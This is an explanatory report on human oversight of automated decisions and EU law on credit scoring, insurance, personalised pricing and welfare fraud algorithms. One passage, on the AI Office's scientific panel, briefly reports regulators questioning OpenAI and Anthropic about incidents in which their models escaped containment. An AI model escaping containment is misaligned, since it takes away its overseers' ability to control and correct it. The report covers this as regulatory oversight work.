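An organisation needs to know how often the system is wrong before it can tell whether its overseers do any good. It could find out by having experts assess a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendations.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies make governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

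The housing office's managers might reject a tool that ranks one applicant in ten wrongly, but accept it once they hear that a clerk checks every name. When a family wrongly misses out on a flat, the supplier can say that its tool only makes recommendations, and the office can say that the clerk approved the list. The blame then falls on the clerk, who had twelve seconds to check each name.

Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

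The housing office could easily test whether its clerks catch errors by putting 20 deliberately wrong rankings into a practice list of 200 and counting how many the clerks find in 40 minutes. If they found three, the office could no longer present the clerks as a safeguard.

Supporters of oversight can reply that it fails mostly because organisations design it badly. Green acknowledges some evidence for this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse often overrode a risk score when it was wrong. Experiments have also found that people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to think about a case before they see its answer.

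The EDPS recommends several measures of this kind. Overseers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's, and train on examples of its past failures. Two people can assess the same case independently. Airport security uses another method that could serve as a model. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and measures how well they do.

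The main difficulty is time. If two clerks independently spent five minutes on each of 200 applicants, they would need 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours, for a single list. The office probably bought the software to avoid that work. It could check a random 10% instead, which would take one clerk 100 minutes. But sampling normally happens after the decisions have taken effect, and mistakes affecting the other 180 applicants could go unnoticed. The clerk would use her time better if she combined a small sample with appeals, because applicants who appeal would direct her to decisions that may be wrong.

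Despite their differences, Green and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) both warn that relying on people as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and both suggest public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. The EDPS adds in its checklist that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Better design and prior testing are also complementary, since only a test can show whether the better design worked.

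Green is most convincing on the burden of proof. At present an organisation can cite human oversight as a safeguard without showing that its overseers catch mistakes, and an affected person would struggle to show that the overseers miss them. His proposal is weaker on approval, because public review could take months and a majority might approve a tool that works badly for a minority. Public review also suits a town council better than a private bank, which has no voters.

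Another option is to judge the overseer and the software together by their results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend moving from individual overseers to an integrated system, in which organisations monitor final decisions for bias and overseers have a way to explain why they overrode a recommendation. A bank could do this without a public vote by comparing who gets loans, and could then notice if staff overrides were making a fair model's results unfair. But the bank would be checking itself, so someone outside it would still need to be able to verify the results.

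### What can public authorities check for themselves?

A public authority can evaluate an AI system independently only if it has access to the system, people who know how to test it and enough computing power to run the tests. It also needs the power to act on what it finds. If it relies on a company's own test results, it can look for gaps and contradictions, but it may never learn about failures the company did not test for. The Ethics Advice Mechanism reports that in November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, with this dependence in mind, called for more European expertise and testing infrastructure.

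The EU has begun to build this capacity for general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, advises the Office and can alert it to serious risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The Office asked the companies to list all such incidents, say whether they had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

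These are sensible questions, but the companies supply the answers. The AI Office would need its own tests to check them, and when the panel met on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. Its other topics included cyber risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By then, the AI Office had taken its first enforcement actions under the Act.

Enforcement capacity is less developed for the high-risk systems that rank tenants or score borrowers. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* called the delay to the high-risk rules an honest recognition that the means to enforce them were not yet in place across the EU. Providers of credit-scoring software will also be able to assess their own compliance with the Act, without prior certification by an outside body. Enforcement will therefore depend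 largely on whether national authorities have the staff to inspect these systems once they are in use.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows what public scientists can already do. They built their own models, recruited more than a thousand professionals and measured what people and software decided together, which a test of the software alone would have missed. But they did not test a product that any bank uses. To find out whether a bank's overseers correct its scoring system's mistakes, an authority would need access to that system, the bank's records of overrides and the employees who check the scores.

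## How does the principle apply to credit, insurance and prices?

Data protection law and, since November 2026, consumer credit law give the refused loan applicant rights that she can use herself, without waiting for a public authority to test her bank's software. She would have fewer rights over an insurance premium, and hardly any over the price of a pair of shoes.

### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

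Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice split the rule into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. An automatic loan refusal clearly qualifies, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

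Although the article is worded as a right, the Court reads it as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. This matters because someone who doesn't know that software refused her has no reason to object.

An organisation can still let software decide in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
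- The person has explicitly consented.

A bank would normally rely on the contract exception, but the requirement that automation be "necessary" is difficult to interpret. The data protection authorities' guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A lender with thousands of applications a day therefore has a better case for using software than one with 30 a week, which could ask an employee to read them. Consent is a weaker basis, because someone who must either agree or go without the loan is hardly agreeing freely.

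Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She could therefore have an employee review the refusal, and she could explain that the missed payment belongs to a stranger and ask for a different result. The Court held that where a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide the same three safeguards.

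### How a score became a decision

These safeguards were of little use to people whose bank bought its scores from another company. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

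The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that nobody might owe her an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but said it made no decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

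Verfassungsblog (2023) identified a weakness in the ruling within a week. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 after looking at their income. The same score would be a decision at the first bank but perhaps not at the second, and an applicant cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with. SCHUFA responded to the judgment that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own, which is what an agency would need to show to escape the rule.

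Credit agencies covered by the rule also struggle to qualify for an exception. They have no contract with the applicant and rarely have her explicit consent, so they need a law that authorises their scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the existing German law was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. Without a valid law, SCHUFA would have been violating the prohibition.

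German legislators addressed credit scoring in 2026, when they were already changing consumer credit law. A committee report of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, lists a new scoring rule among the changes. The committee describes the rule as a response to a judgment of the EU's court, and as legally secure and friendlier to consumers.

SCHUFA has also introduced a simpler score, which uses 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. People can look up how many points each criterion gave them, which is an improvement on the broad outline that OQ received. However, one of the criteria is how long someone has lived at their current address, which tenants can't always control.

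### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. The article would list the situations in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone.

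The second change would have the bigger practical effect, mostly outside large banks. A landlord who receives 40 applications for a flat could read them in an afternoon, so at present he would struggle to argue that he needs software to choose. Under the proposal, he could let software reject 39 of them even though he could have read them all himself. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but they would have to know about it and use it.

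The argument for the change is that companies can't tell from the present wording when the contract exception applies. A strict reading of "necessary" would make the exception apply to almost nothing, because a person could in theory make almost any decision, while a loose reading would make it cover everything. Companies that want to offer instant decisions would benefit from knowing which reading is right before they build the system.

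In their joint opinion of February 2026, the data protection authorities (the EDPB and EDPS) accepted that Article 22 needs clarifying but asked legislators to keep the prohibition in principle. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* notes that they wanted the wording to reflect how the Court of Justice has interpreted the article. According to the legal news site Lexgo, they also wanted the text to state explicitly that individuals can invoke Article 22 themselves. This matters because a list of conditions for companies is easier to treat as a matter between companies and regulators, in which a refused applicant has no say.

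The rewording is not yet law. The Brussels Times reported in *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) that only the AI part of the digital package was in force when the Commission published its annual review of simplification in early November 2026. The current Article 22 therefore still applies to anyone refused a loan in December 2026.

### What the new Consumer Credit Directive adds

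Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has given borrowers in many EU countries a second set of rights. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026).

The directive's safeguards apply whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing, while the GDPR's apply when a decision is based solely on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the directive's safeguards by having an employee sign the refusal.

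| How the bank reached its decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Its own software refused the loan | Applies to the bank | Applies to the bank |
| It nearly always follows a credit agency's score | Applies to the agency, and to the bank too if no employee has a real say | Applies to the bank |
| An employee weighed a score against other evidence | Probably does not apply | Applies to the bank |

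The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the check, including the logic and risks of the automated part and how it affected the decision. She can also give her point of view and have a person review both the check and the decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, lenders must tell people that they can ask for human intervention, and keep records of their procedures and of the financial information they used. Those records could help her a lot in a dispute, because they make it hard for the bank to invent a new reason for the refusal later.

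The directive also limits the data lenders may use. A credit check must be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

A Finnish case shows why such limits are useful. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal examined a lender that had refused a man credit to buy building materials online. The lender had scored him on statistics about people of his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, without assessing his own income or payment record. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine. It relied on discrimination law, which required showing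 that the man had been treated worse because of a protected characteristic. Under the directive, he could also object that the lender had used the wrong kind of information.

A document of the Austrian Parliament lists a ban on lending after a negative credit check among the directive's main innovations. The ban protects people from debts they can't repay, but it also limits what the reviewer can do for the applicant. He can correct a mistake in her file, but if the file is right and the check is still negative, he is not supposed to approve the loan.

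The directive will also increase the number of automated checks. In Finland, lenders must now check people's ability to pay even for most credit without interest or fees, as Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports. Shops can't afford to have employees check everyone who wants to pay for a €60 jacket next month, so software will do nearly all of this work. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retailers' association Handelsverband welcomes the protection against excessive debt but warns of high bureaucratic costs and less freedom in how people pay. Shoppers who used to get instalments without questions may find the check intrusive. But small debts add up, and German lenders must now count existing "buy now, pay later" debts when someone applies for another loan. The Hamburg research institute iff (2026) calls this the central lever against excessive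 debt, although it finds the German law less clear about other kinds of income and spending.

### Which countries have put it into law

Because this is a directive, the applicant's rights against a private bank depend on her country's legislation. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt that legislation. The Cyprus News Agency reported that in early 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to notify it that they had fully written the directive into national law. The exceptions were Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

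On 1 October 2026, seven weeks before the rules were due to apply, 16 countries had still not told the Commission that they had fully written them into national law, according to The Portugal Brief's *Brussels Fires Twelve Legal Warnings at Portugal in a Week* (2026). Each had two months to reply before the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Denmark, Hungary, Slovakia | Adopted by the end of 2025 |
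| France | Adopted in September 2025, although the Commission still considered its notification incomplete in January 2026 |
| Italy | Adopted, with an adaptation period that may depend on rules from the Bank of Italy |
| Finland | Adopted; applies from 20 November 2026 |
| Germany | Adopted in spring 2026 |
| Austria | Consumer Credit Act 2026; applies from 20 November 2026 |
| Portugal, Spain | Full transposition not notified by 1 October 2026 |

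The first four rows draw on Vixio's February survey, *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026), and on Demokraatti and Radar Digital. For Germany, SPD-Fraktion's *Umsetzung der EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) records that parliament passed the law on 17 April, and the act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette a month later. Ireland had not published its law when the law firm A&L Goodbody reported on the directive in May. Europa Press' *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026) describes the Commission's letter of 1 October to Spain as an ultimatum.

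A borrower in Lisbon generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank. She can ask a court to interpret existing Portuguese law in line with it, or sue the state for her losses, but few people would do that over a car loan. The GDPR still protects her in the meantime, but its Article 22 probably doesn't apply if an employee signed the refusal. She is worst off in that case, because the directive's safeguards may not exist in Portugal yet either.

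### The refused applicant's rights, in order

Suppose the woman in the loan example lives in Germany and applies in December 2026. Her rights come into play roughly as follows.

1. **The advertisement.** It must carry a clear warning that borrowing costs money. If the bank used automated processing to personalise its offer to her, it must tell her so. That duty covers the bank's offer, and not the platform's reasons for showing her the advertisement.
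2. **The refusal.** The bank must tell her without delay that it has refused her, that it used automated processing, and that she can ask for a human assessment. If it refused her because of a credit database, it must also tell her which one and what categories of data it took into account.
3. **The explanation.** She asks the bank why it refused her. She also uses the GDPR to ask the bank and the credit agency for copies of her data, and finds the stranger's missed payment.
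4. **The correction.** She asks the agency to remove the entry. It normally has a month to act, and must usually pass the correction on to the companies that received the wrong data.
5. **The review.** She sends the bank the corrected record and asks an employee to reconsider. With the missed payment gone, her score rises from 42 to the 50 she needs.
6. **The complaint.** If the bank still refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, use an out-of-court scheme for credit disputes, or sue.

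If she asks for the review before she has seen her file, the employee will probably look at the same wrong record and reach the same result. But if she sees her file first, the whole process could take two months or more, and the directive sets no deadline for the review. If she needs the money quickly, she will have given up by then or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A bank could make the process much shorter by including the disputed record in its refusal letter.

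### Does automated scoring widen access to credit?

Lenders argue that rules like these put useful technology at risk. An automated check costs very little, so a bank can offer small loans that would not earn enough to cover an employee's time. Software also applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a branch manager may favour people like himself. If scoring predicts defaults better, the lender loses less money and can charge reliable borrowers less.

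There is good evidence that scoring cuts losses. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studied an American company that lends to car buyers with poor credit records. After the company adopted automated scoring, its profit rose by about $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers, and half from offering larger loans to safer ones. The paper doesn't measure how either group of borrowers fared.

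New kinds of data might help people who have no credit history. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Berg, Burg and colleagues examined about 250,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop that let customers pay later. The study used traces that any website can collect, such as the type of phone, the email provider and the time of day. When one customer who paid was compared with one who defaulted, these traces correctly identified the defaulter about 70% of the time, compared with 68% for a credit agency's score. Combining the two raised this to 74%. The traces also worked for customers whom the agency could not score.

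This is the strongest argument against strict limits on data, and it conflicts with the principle. A woman with no credit history might get a loan because she owns an iPhone, while another might be refused one because she shops at midnight, and neither would guess the reason. The directive's wording makes such data hard to use for credit checks, since the brand of a phone is not obviously a financial circumstance. The law firm Noerr reports that the German act is stricter than before about what information lenders may use. Some people with little credit history will probably be refused as a result. That seems acceptable if lenders can use better evidence instead, such as a record of rent paid on time, which an applicant can understand, check and do something about.

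The claim that better models help everyone is weaker. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared older statistical methods with newer machine-learning models on American mortgage data. The newer models predicted defaults better and would have slightly increased the share of people who got loans, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from them than white borrowers. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that American credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their files contain less information, and a better model can do little about that.

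All of this research except the furniture study is American, and European lenders use different data under different laws. The research is stronger evidence for using scoring than for objecting to explanation and review. None of these studies suggests that a bank would predict defaults less accurately if it told applicants why it refused them.

### Insurance

Insurers have always sorted people by risk, so the principle is harder to apply to them. Suppose 100 people want health cover. Ninety of them will cost the insurer an average of €200 a year each, and ten will cost €2,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone €380 to break even. If it uses software that tells them apart perfectly and charges each group what it costs, 90 people save €180 a year and ten pay €1,620 more. Those ten can't afford the cover, even if they understand exactly why the price went up and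 every fact in their files is correct.

The AI Act classifies systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. From December 2027, insurers will therefore have to assign people to oversee these systems and tell customers about their use. Before first using one, they will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's preamble cites the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination as the reason. But the Act doesn't forbid an insurer from charging the ten people €2,000. Other laws set limits of that kind. One, in the Consumer Credit Directive, could affect the loan applicant if her bank requires life insurance with the loan. Insurers may not use a past cancer diagnosis to price such a policy once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each country chooses the period, up to a maximum of 15 years.

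Car and home insurance are not on the AI Act's list, although insurers use AI more there than in life insurance. In a survey by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), published in 2024, half of the non-life insurers said they already used AI, compared with about a quarter of life insurers.

Mistreatment in car insurance is also well documented. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues requested quotes from an Italian comparison website for invented drivers who differed in only one respect. Although the law forbids insurers to use birthplace or gender, both influenced the price, an effect that no customer could have discovered from her own quotes. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

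In August 2025, EIOPA published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which tells national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Under the Opinion, insurers should manage the data they use, keep records, watch for unfair results, have people oversee the systems and be able to explain outcomes in terms that suit the audience. They can do less where the risk is smaller. A supervisor could now expect an insurer to run an audit like the Italian one on itself.

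The opinion creates no new legal duties or customer rights. One defence of this is that a wrong car insurance quote does less harm than a refused life policy, and that drivers can compare ten insurers in a few minutes. This defence works only if the insurers make different mistakes. It is also weak where car insurance is compulsory, because someone who needs to drive to work can't respond to a bad price by going without insurance.

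Insurers can also use software to predict how large a price increase a customer will accept, which has nothing to do with risk. In "price walking", an insurer raises the premium at each renewal for people who are unlikely to shop around. A driver who starts at €400 and pays 5% more each year will pay about €510 in the sixth year, even if a new customer with the same risk still pays €400. EIOPA told supervisors in 2023 that such repeated increases can be unfair. The United Kingdom went further and banned the practice for home and car insurance in 2022. Under the ban, loyal customers pay no more at renewal than equivalent new ones, even if they never learn how the pricing works.

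### Personalised prices

Shops can also personalise prices for ordinary goods, and EU law mostly just requires them to disclose it. Since May 2022, an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers before they buy if they have personalised the price through automated decision-making. This duty does not apply to prices that change with demand in the same way for everyone, as air fares often do.

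People learn little from the notice. Suppose a shopper sees shoes for €90 with a line stating that the price was personalised. She doesn't learn what data the shop used, what other people pay, or whether €90 is a discount or a surcharge. Because of the notice, she knows she could log out and check the price on another device, but the shop doesn't have to offer her a standard price.

Tinder's case suggests that companies do not always give even this much information. Swedish and Dutch consumer authorities found that the dating app charged people different prices for its premium services without telling them. In 2024 Tinder promised the authorities and the Commission that it would tell users when it personalised discounts by automated means, and explain why.

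Researchers have found less personalised pricing than many people suspect. For a European Commission study published in 2018, shoppers visited 160 websites selling televisions, shoes, hotel rooms or air tickets in eight EU countries. They compared what they saw when a site could recognise them and when it could not. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of cases, and the median difference was less than 1.6%, or about €1.40 on a €90 pair of shoes. An earlier American study, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak and colleagues, 2014), used the accounts of about 300 real people and found some form of personalisation on nine of 16 popular shopping and travel sites.

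The Commission's study found that 61% of the sites personalised the order of products. This can cost a shopper more than a personalised price. If a site shows her €120 shoes first because it predicts that she won't scroll down to the €90 pair, she pays €30 more, even though each pair has the same price for everyone. The duty to disclose personalised prices doesn't cover personalised ranking.

Both studies are also old, and pricing software has improved since. They could not detect discounts that a shop sends to one customer's phone. Companies do have an incentive to personalise prices. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports an experiment with an online recruitment company in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less than under the single price, although customers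 as a whole were worse off.

That result complicates the case against personalised prices. If a shop charges wealthier people more and poorer people less, a ban would hurt some of those who most need a discount. But the software is meant to identify people who will pay more, and they are not always rich. They may be in a hurry, unable to compare offers, or short of money and without alternatives. The woman in the loan example fits the last description. If her bank had approved her loan and used its predictions to set the interest rate, it would have had to tell her that the offer was personalised, but not how much less someone with the same risk and more choice would have paid.

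## How does the principle apply to benefits and other public services?

Unlike a shopper who dislikes a personalised price, the woman in the loan example can't go elsewhere if she claims housing benefit. Only one office can pay it, and she may need the money for next month's rent.

### What changes when the state decides

A benefits claimant has almost no choice, because the office will not pay her without her data and she cannot take her claim to a competitor. In return, she should have more control. Public authorities generally have to give reasons when they decide against someone, and courts can review those decisions. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds a benefits office directly, whereas it affects a private bank only through the state.

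These protections can come too late. If the office stops a benefit of €700 a month and her appeal takes six months, she will be €4,200 short by the time she wins. Rights also depend on working equipment. The Conseil d'État's *Public services* describes a May 2026 ruling in which the court ordered the state to guarantee normal access to France's online platform for foreigners. The judges held that an authority must make sure people can actually complete procedures and exercise their rights.

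The duty to give reasons also has a large gap. In the cases below, the software picked out people for officials to check rather than refusing claims. A check can involve bank statements, interviews and a home visit, but authorities don't usually treat starting a check as a decision, so they rarely explain why they chose a particular person.

### What the AI Act asks of a benefits office

The AI Act classifies a public authority's system as high-risk if it evaluates whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the preamble, people who depend on benefits are typically vulnerable in relation to the authority. Annex III does not list choosing claimants for fraud checks, but checking whether someone was entitled to a benefit is hard to separate from evaluating their eligibility. The Act exempts some systems that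 only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, so an authority could not avoid the rules by calling a personal risk score preparatory.

It might argue instead that its score is not AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a traditional statistical formula. A claimant who is wrongly singled out is no better off if a simple formula was used rather than a neural network.

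Under Article 27, public bodies must also carry out a fundamental-rights assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They have to describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

Public offices must send the results of the assessment to the supervisory authority and put a summary in an EU database. Nobody has to approve the assessment, and the article does not require an office to abandon a system that does badly. The assessment's value depends on how honestly officials look for problems.

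Public authorities could find some biases in their systems without running any software. Rotterdam used, and later dropped, a fraud score that disproportionately affected migrant mothers in poor areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias in advance by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

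The assessment becomes compulsory with the other duties for deployers in December 2027, though public authorities have until August 2030 for their older systems.

### When is a fraud score "social scoring"?

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Social scoring systems use AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. They are banned if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* notes that the ban applies to companies as well as public authorities.

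In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, a welfare agency estimates how likely recipients of household allowances are to commit fraud. It uses facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a recipient's behaviour on social media or the nationality of her spouse. The Commission considers this prohibited, but it accepts that an agency may estimate the risk of fraud from relevant, lawfully collected data, because checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim. In another example, a public agency scores families to find children at risk, and the problem is that it treats parents disproportionately harshly over minor matters such as missed doctor's appointments.

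Under the guidelines, being singled out for an extra inspection can be unfavourable treatment even if the inspector finds nothing. This helps claimants, since most never learn what legal harm an inspection did them. But the ban does little against scores built from ordinary benefit records, which most agencies would use. A model that relies only on income, rent and family size can still lead agencies to inspect mainly poor households.

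### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the software also changed itself as it ran, without meaningful human oversight, and flagged non-Dutch people more often. The officials were not told why an application had scored high, so they had little chance of spotting a bad reason.

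Most of the financial damage came after a family was flagged. For example, a family's childcare might cost €10,000 a year, of which the state paid €8,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,800, the authority could demand the whole €8,000 back. A proportionate rule would have cost them a few hundred euros at most. The authority read the law this way for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials also classified many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of normal repayment plans.

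Some families had their benefits stopped without any score being used. In 2014 a fraud team suspected one childminding agency and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, though it had no individual evidence against most of them.

The software therefore partly determined who suffered, but how much they suffered depended mostly on the law and its administration. A fair model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a family would still have lost €8,000 over a €200 gap. Under a proportionate rule, the biased model would still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have been ruined. Amnesty International reports that the results included evictions, mental illness and divorces.

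In late 2020, the number of affected parents was estimated at around 26,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who had applied. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion, and the state has also cancelled many debts. Some parents have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

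The parents lacked all three abilities. They did not know that software had scored them or that nationality was a factor, they could not get the benefit elsewhere, and their appeals failed because the courts applied the same harsh rule. The failed appeals are the most troubling, since a right to contest a decision is of little help if the law itself is unreasonable.

### Why secrecy sank SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication), another Dutch system, let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, to find people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in a few neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

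The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it, but they objected to the lack of safeguards. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. It also did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report on them. The court therefore could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and people could not defend themselves against reports they did not know about.

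The court faulted the SyRI legislation because it let the state search large amounts of data with too little scrutiny. The ruling did not establish that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the software was good or bad. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

The argument about adapting behaviour has some force, because a fraudster who knows that inspectors look for round numbers will stop writing them. It is weaker for facts that people cannot easily change or that the authority can verify. Telling a claimant that her age or registered address counts hardly helps her cheat.

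### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid both failures with Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, used 15 factors that did not include gender or ethnic background, and gave the journalists its code and documents when they asked.

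The city trained the model on its own past investigations. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The label also depended on individual officials' judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices.

The first version was clearly biased on the measure the city had chosen. This table converts the Lighthouse Reports figures to numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group.

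| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations equally. The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on that measure, but worse for Dutch applicants on the third, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. If two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, no useful model can satisfy all these measures at once, so someone has to make a choice that is as much political as technical.

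Amsterdam then changed how much weight different past cases had in training, which removed most of the nationality bias in tests. From June to August 2023 it used the new version on real applications. The nationality bias reversed, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Using the model led to more investigations, while the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

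A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports, but the new bias was harder to explain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it had to run the journalists' tests itself. It could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures.

Smart Check failed, but Amsterdam's administration behaved fairly well. Real applicants still faced needless investigations during the pilot, but the city measured the problem and stopped using the software after three months, whereas the Dutch tax authority's model had run for years. Amsterdam was less responsive to the people Smart Check would affect. Its Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the software before the pilot (MIT Technology Review, 2025), but the city went ahead.

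### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, whose local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, still uses a score. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model behind it looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. A legal challenge to the score was apparently undecided in early December 2026.

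Fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net took a case to the Conseil d'État in October 2024. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the group expected a hearing that spring (La Quadrature du Net, *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). La Quadrature du Net wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the outcome relevant to every member state but could delay the ruling by a year or more.

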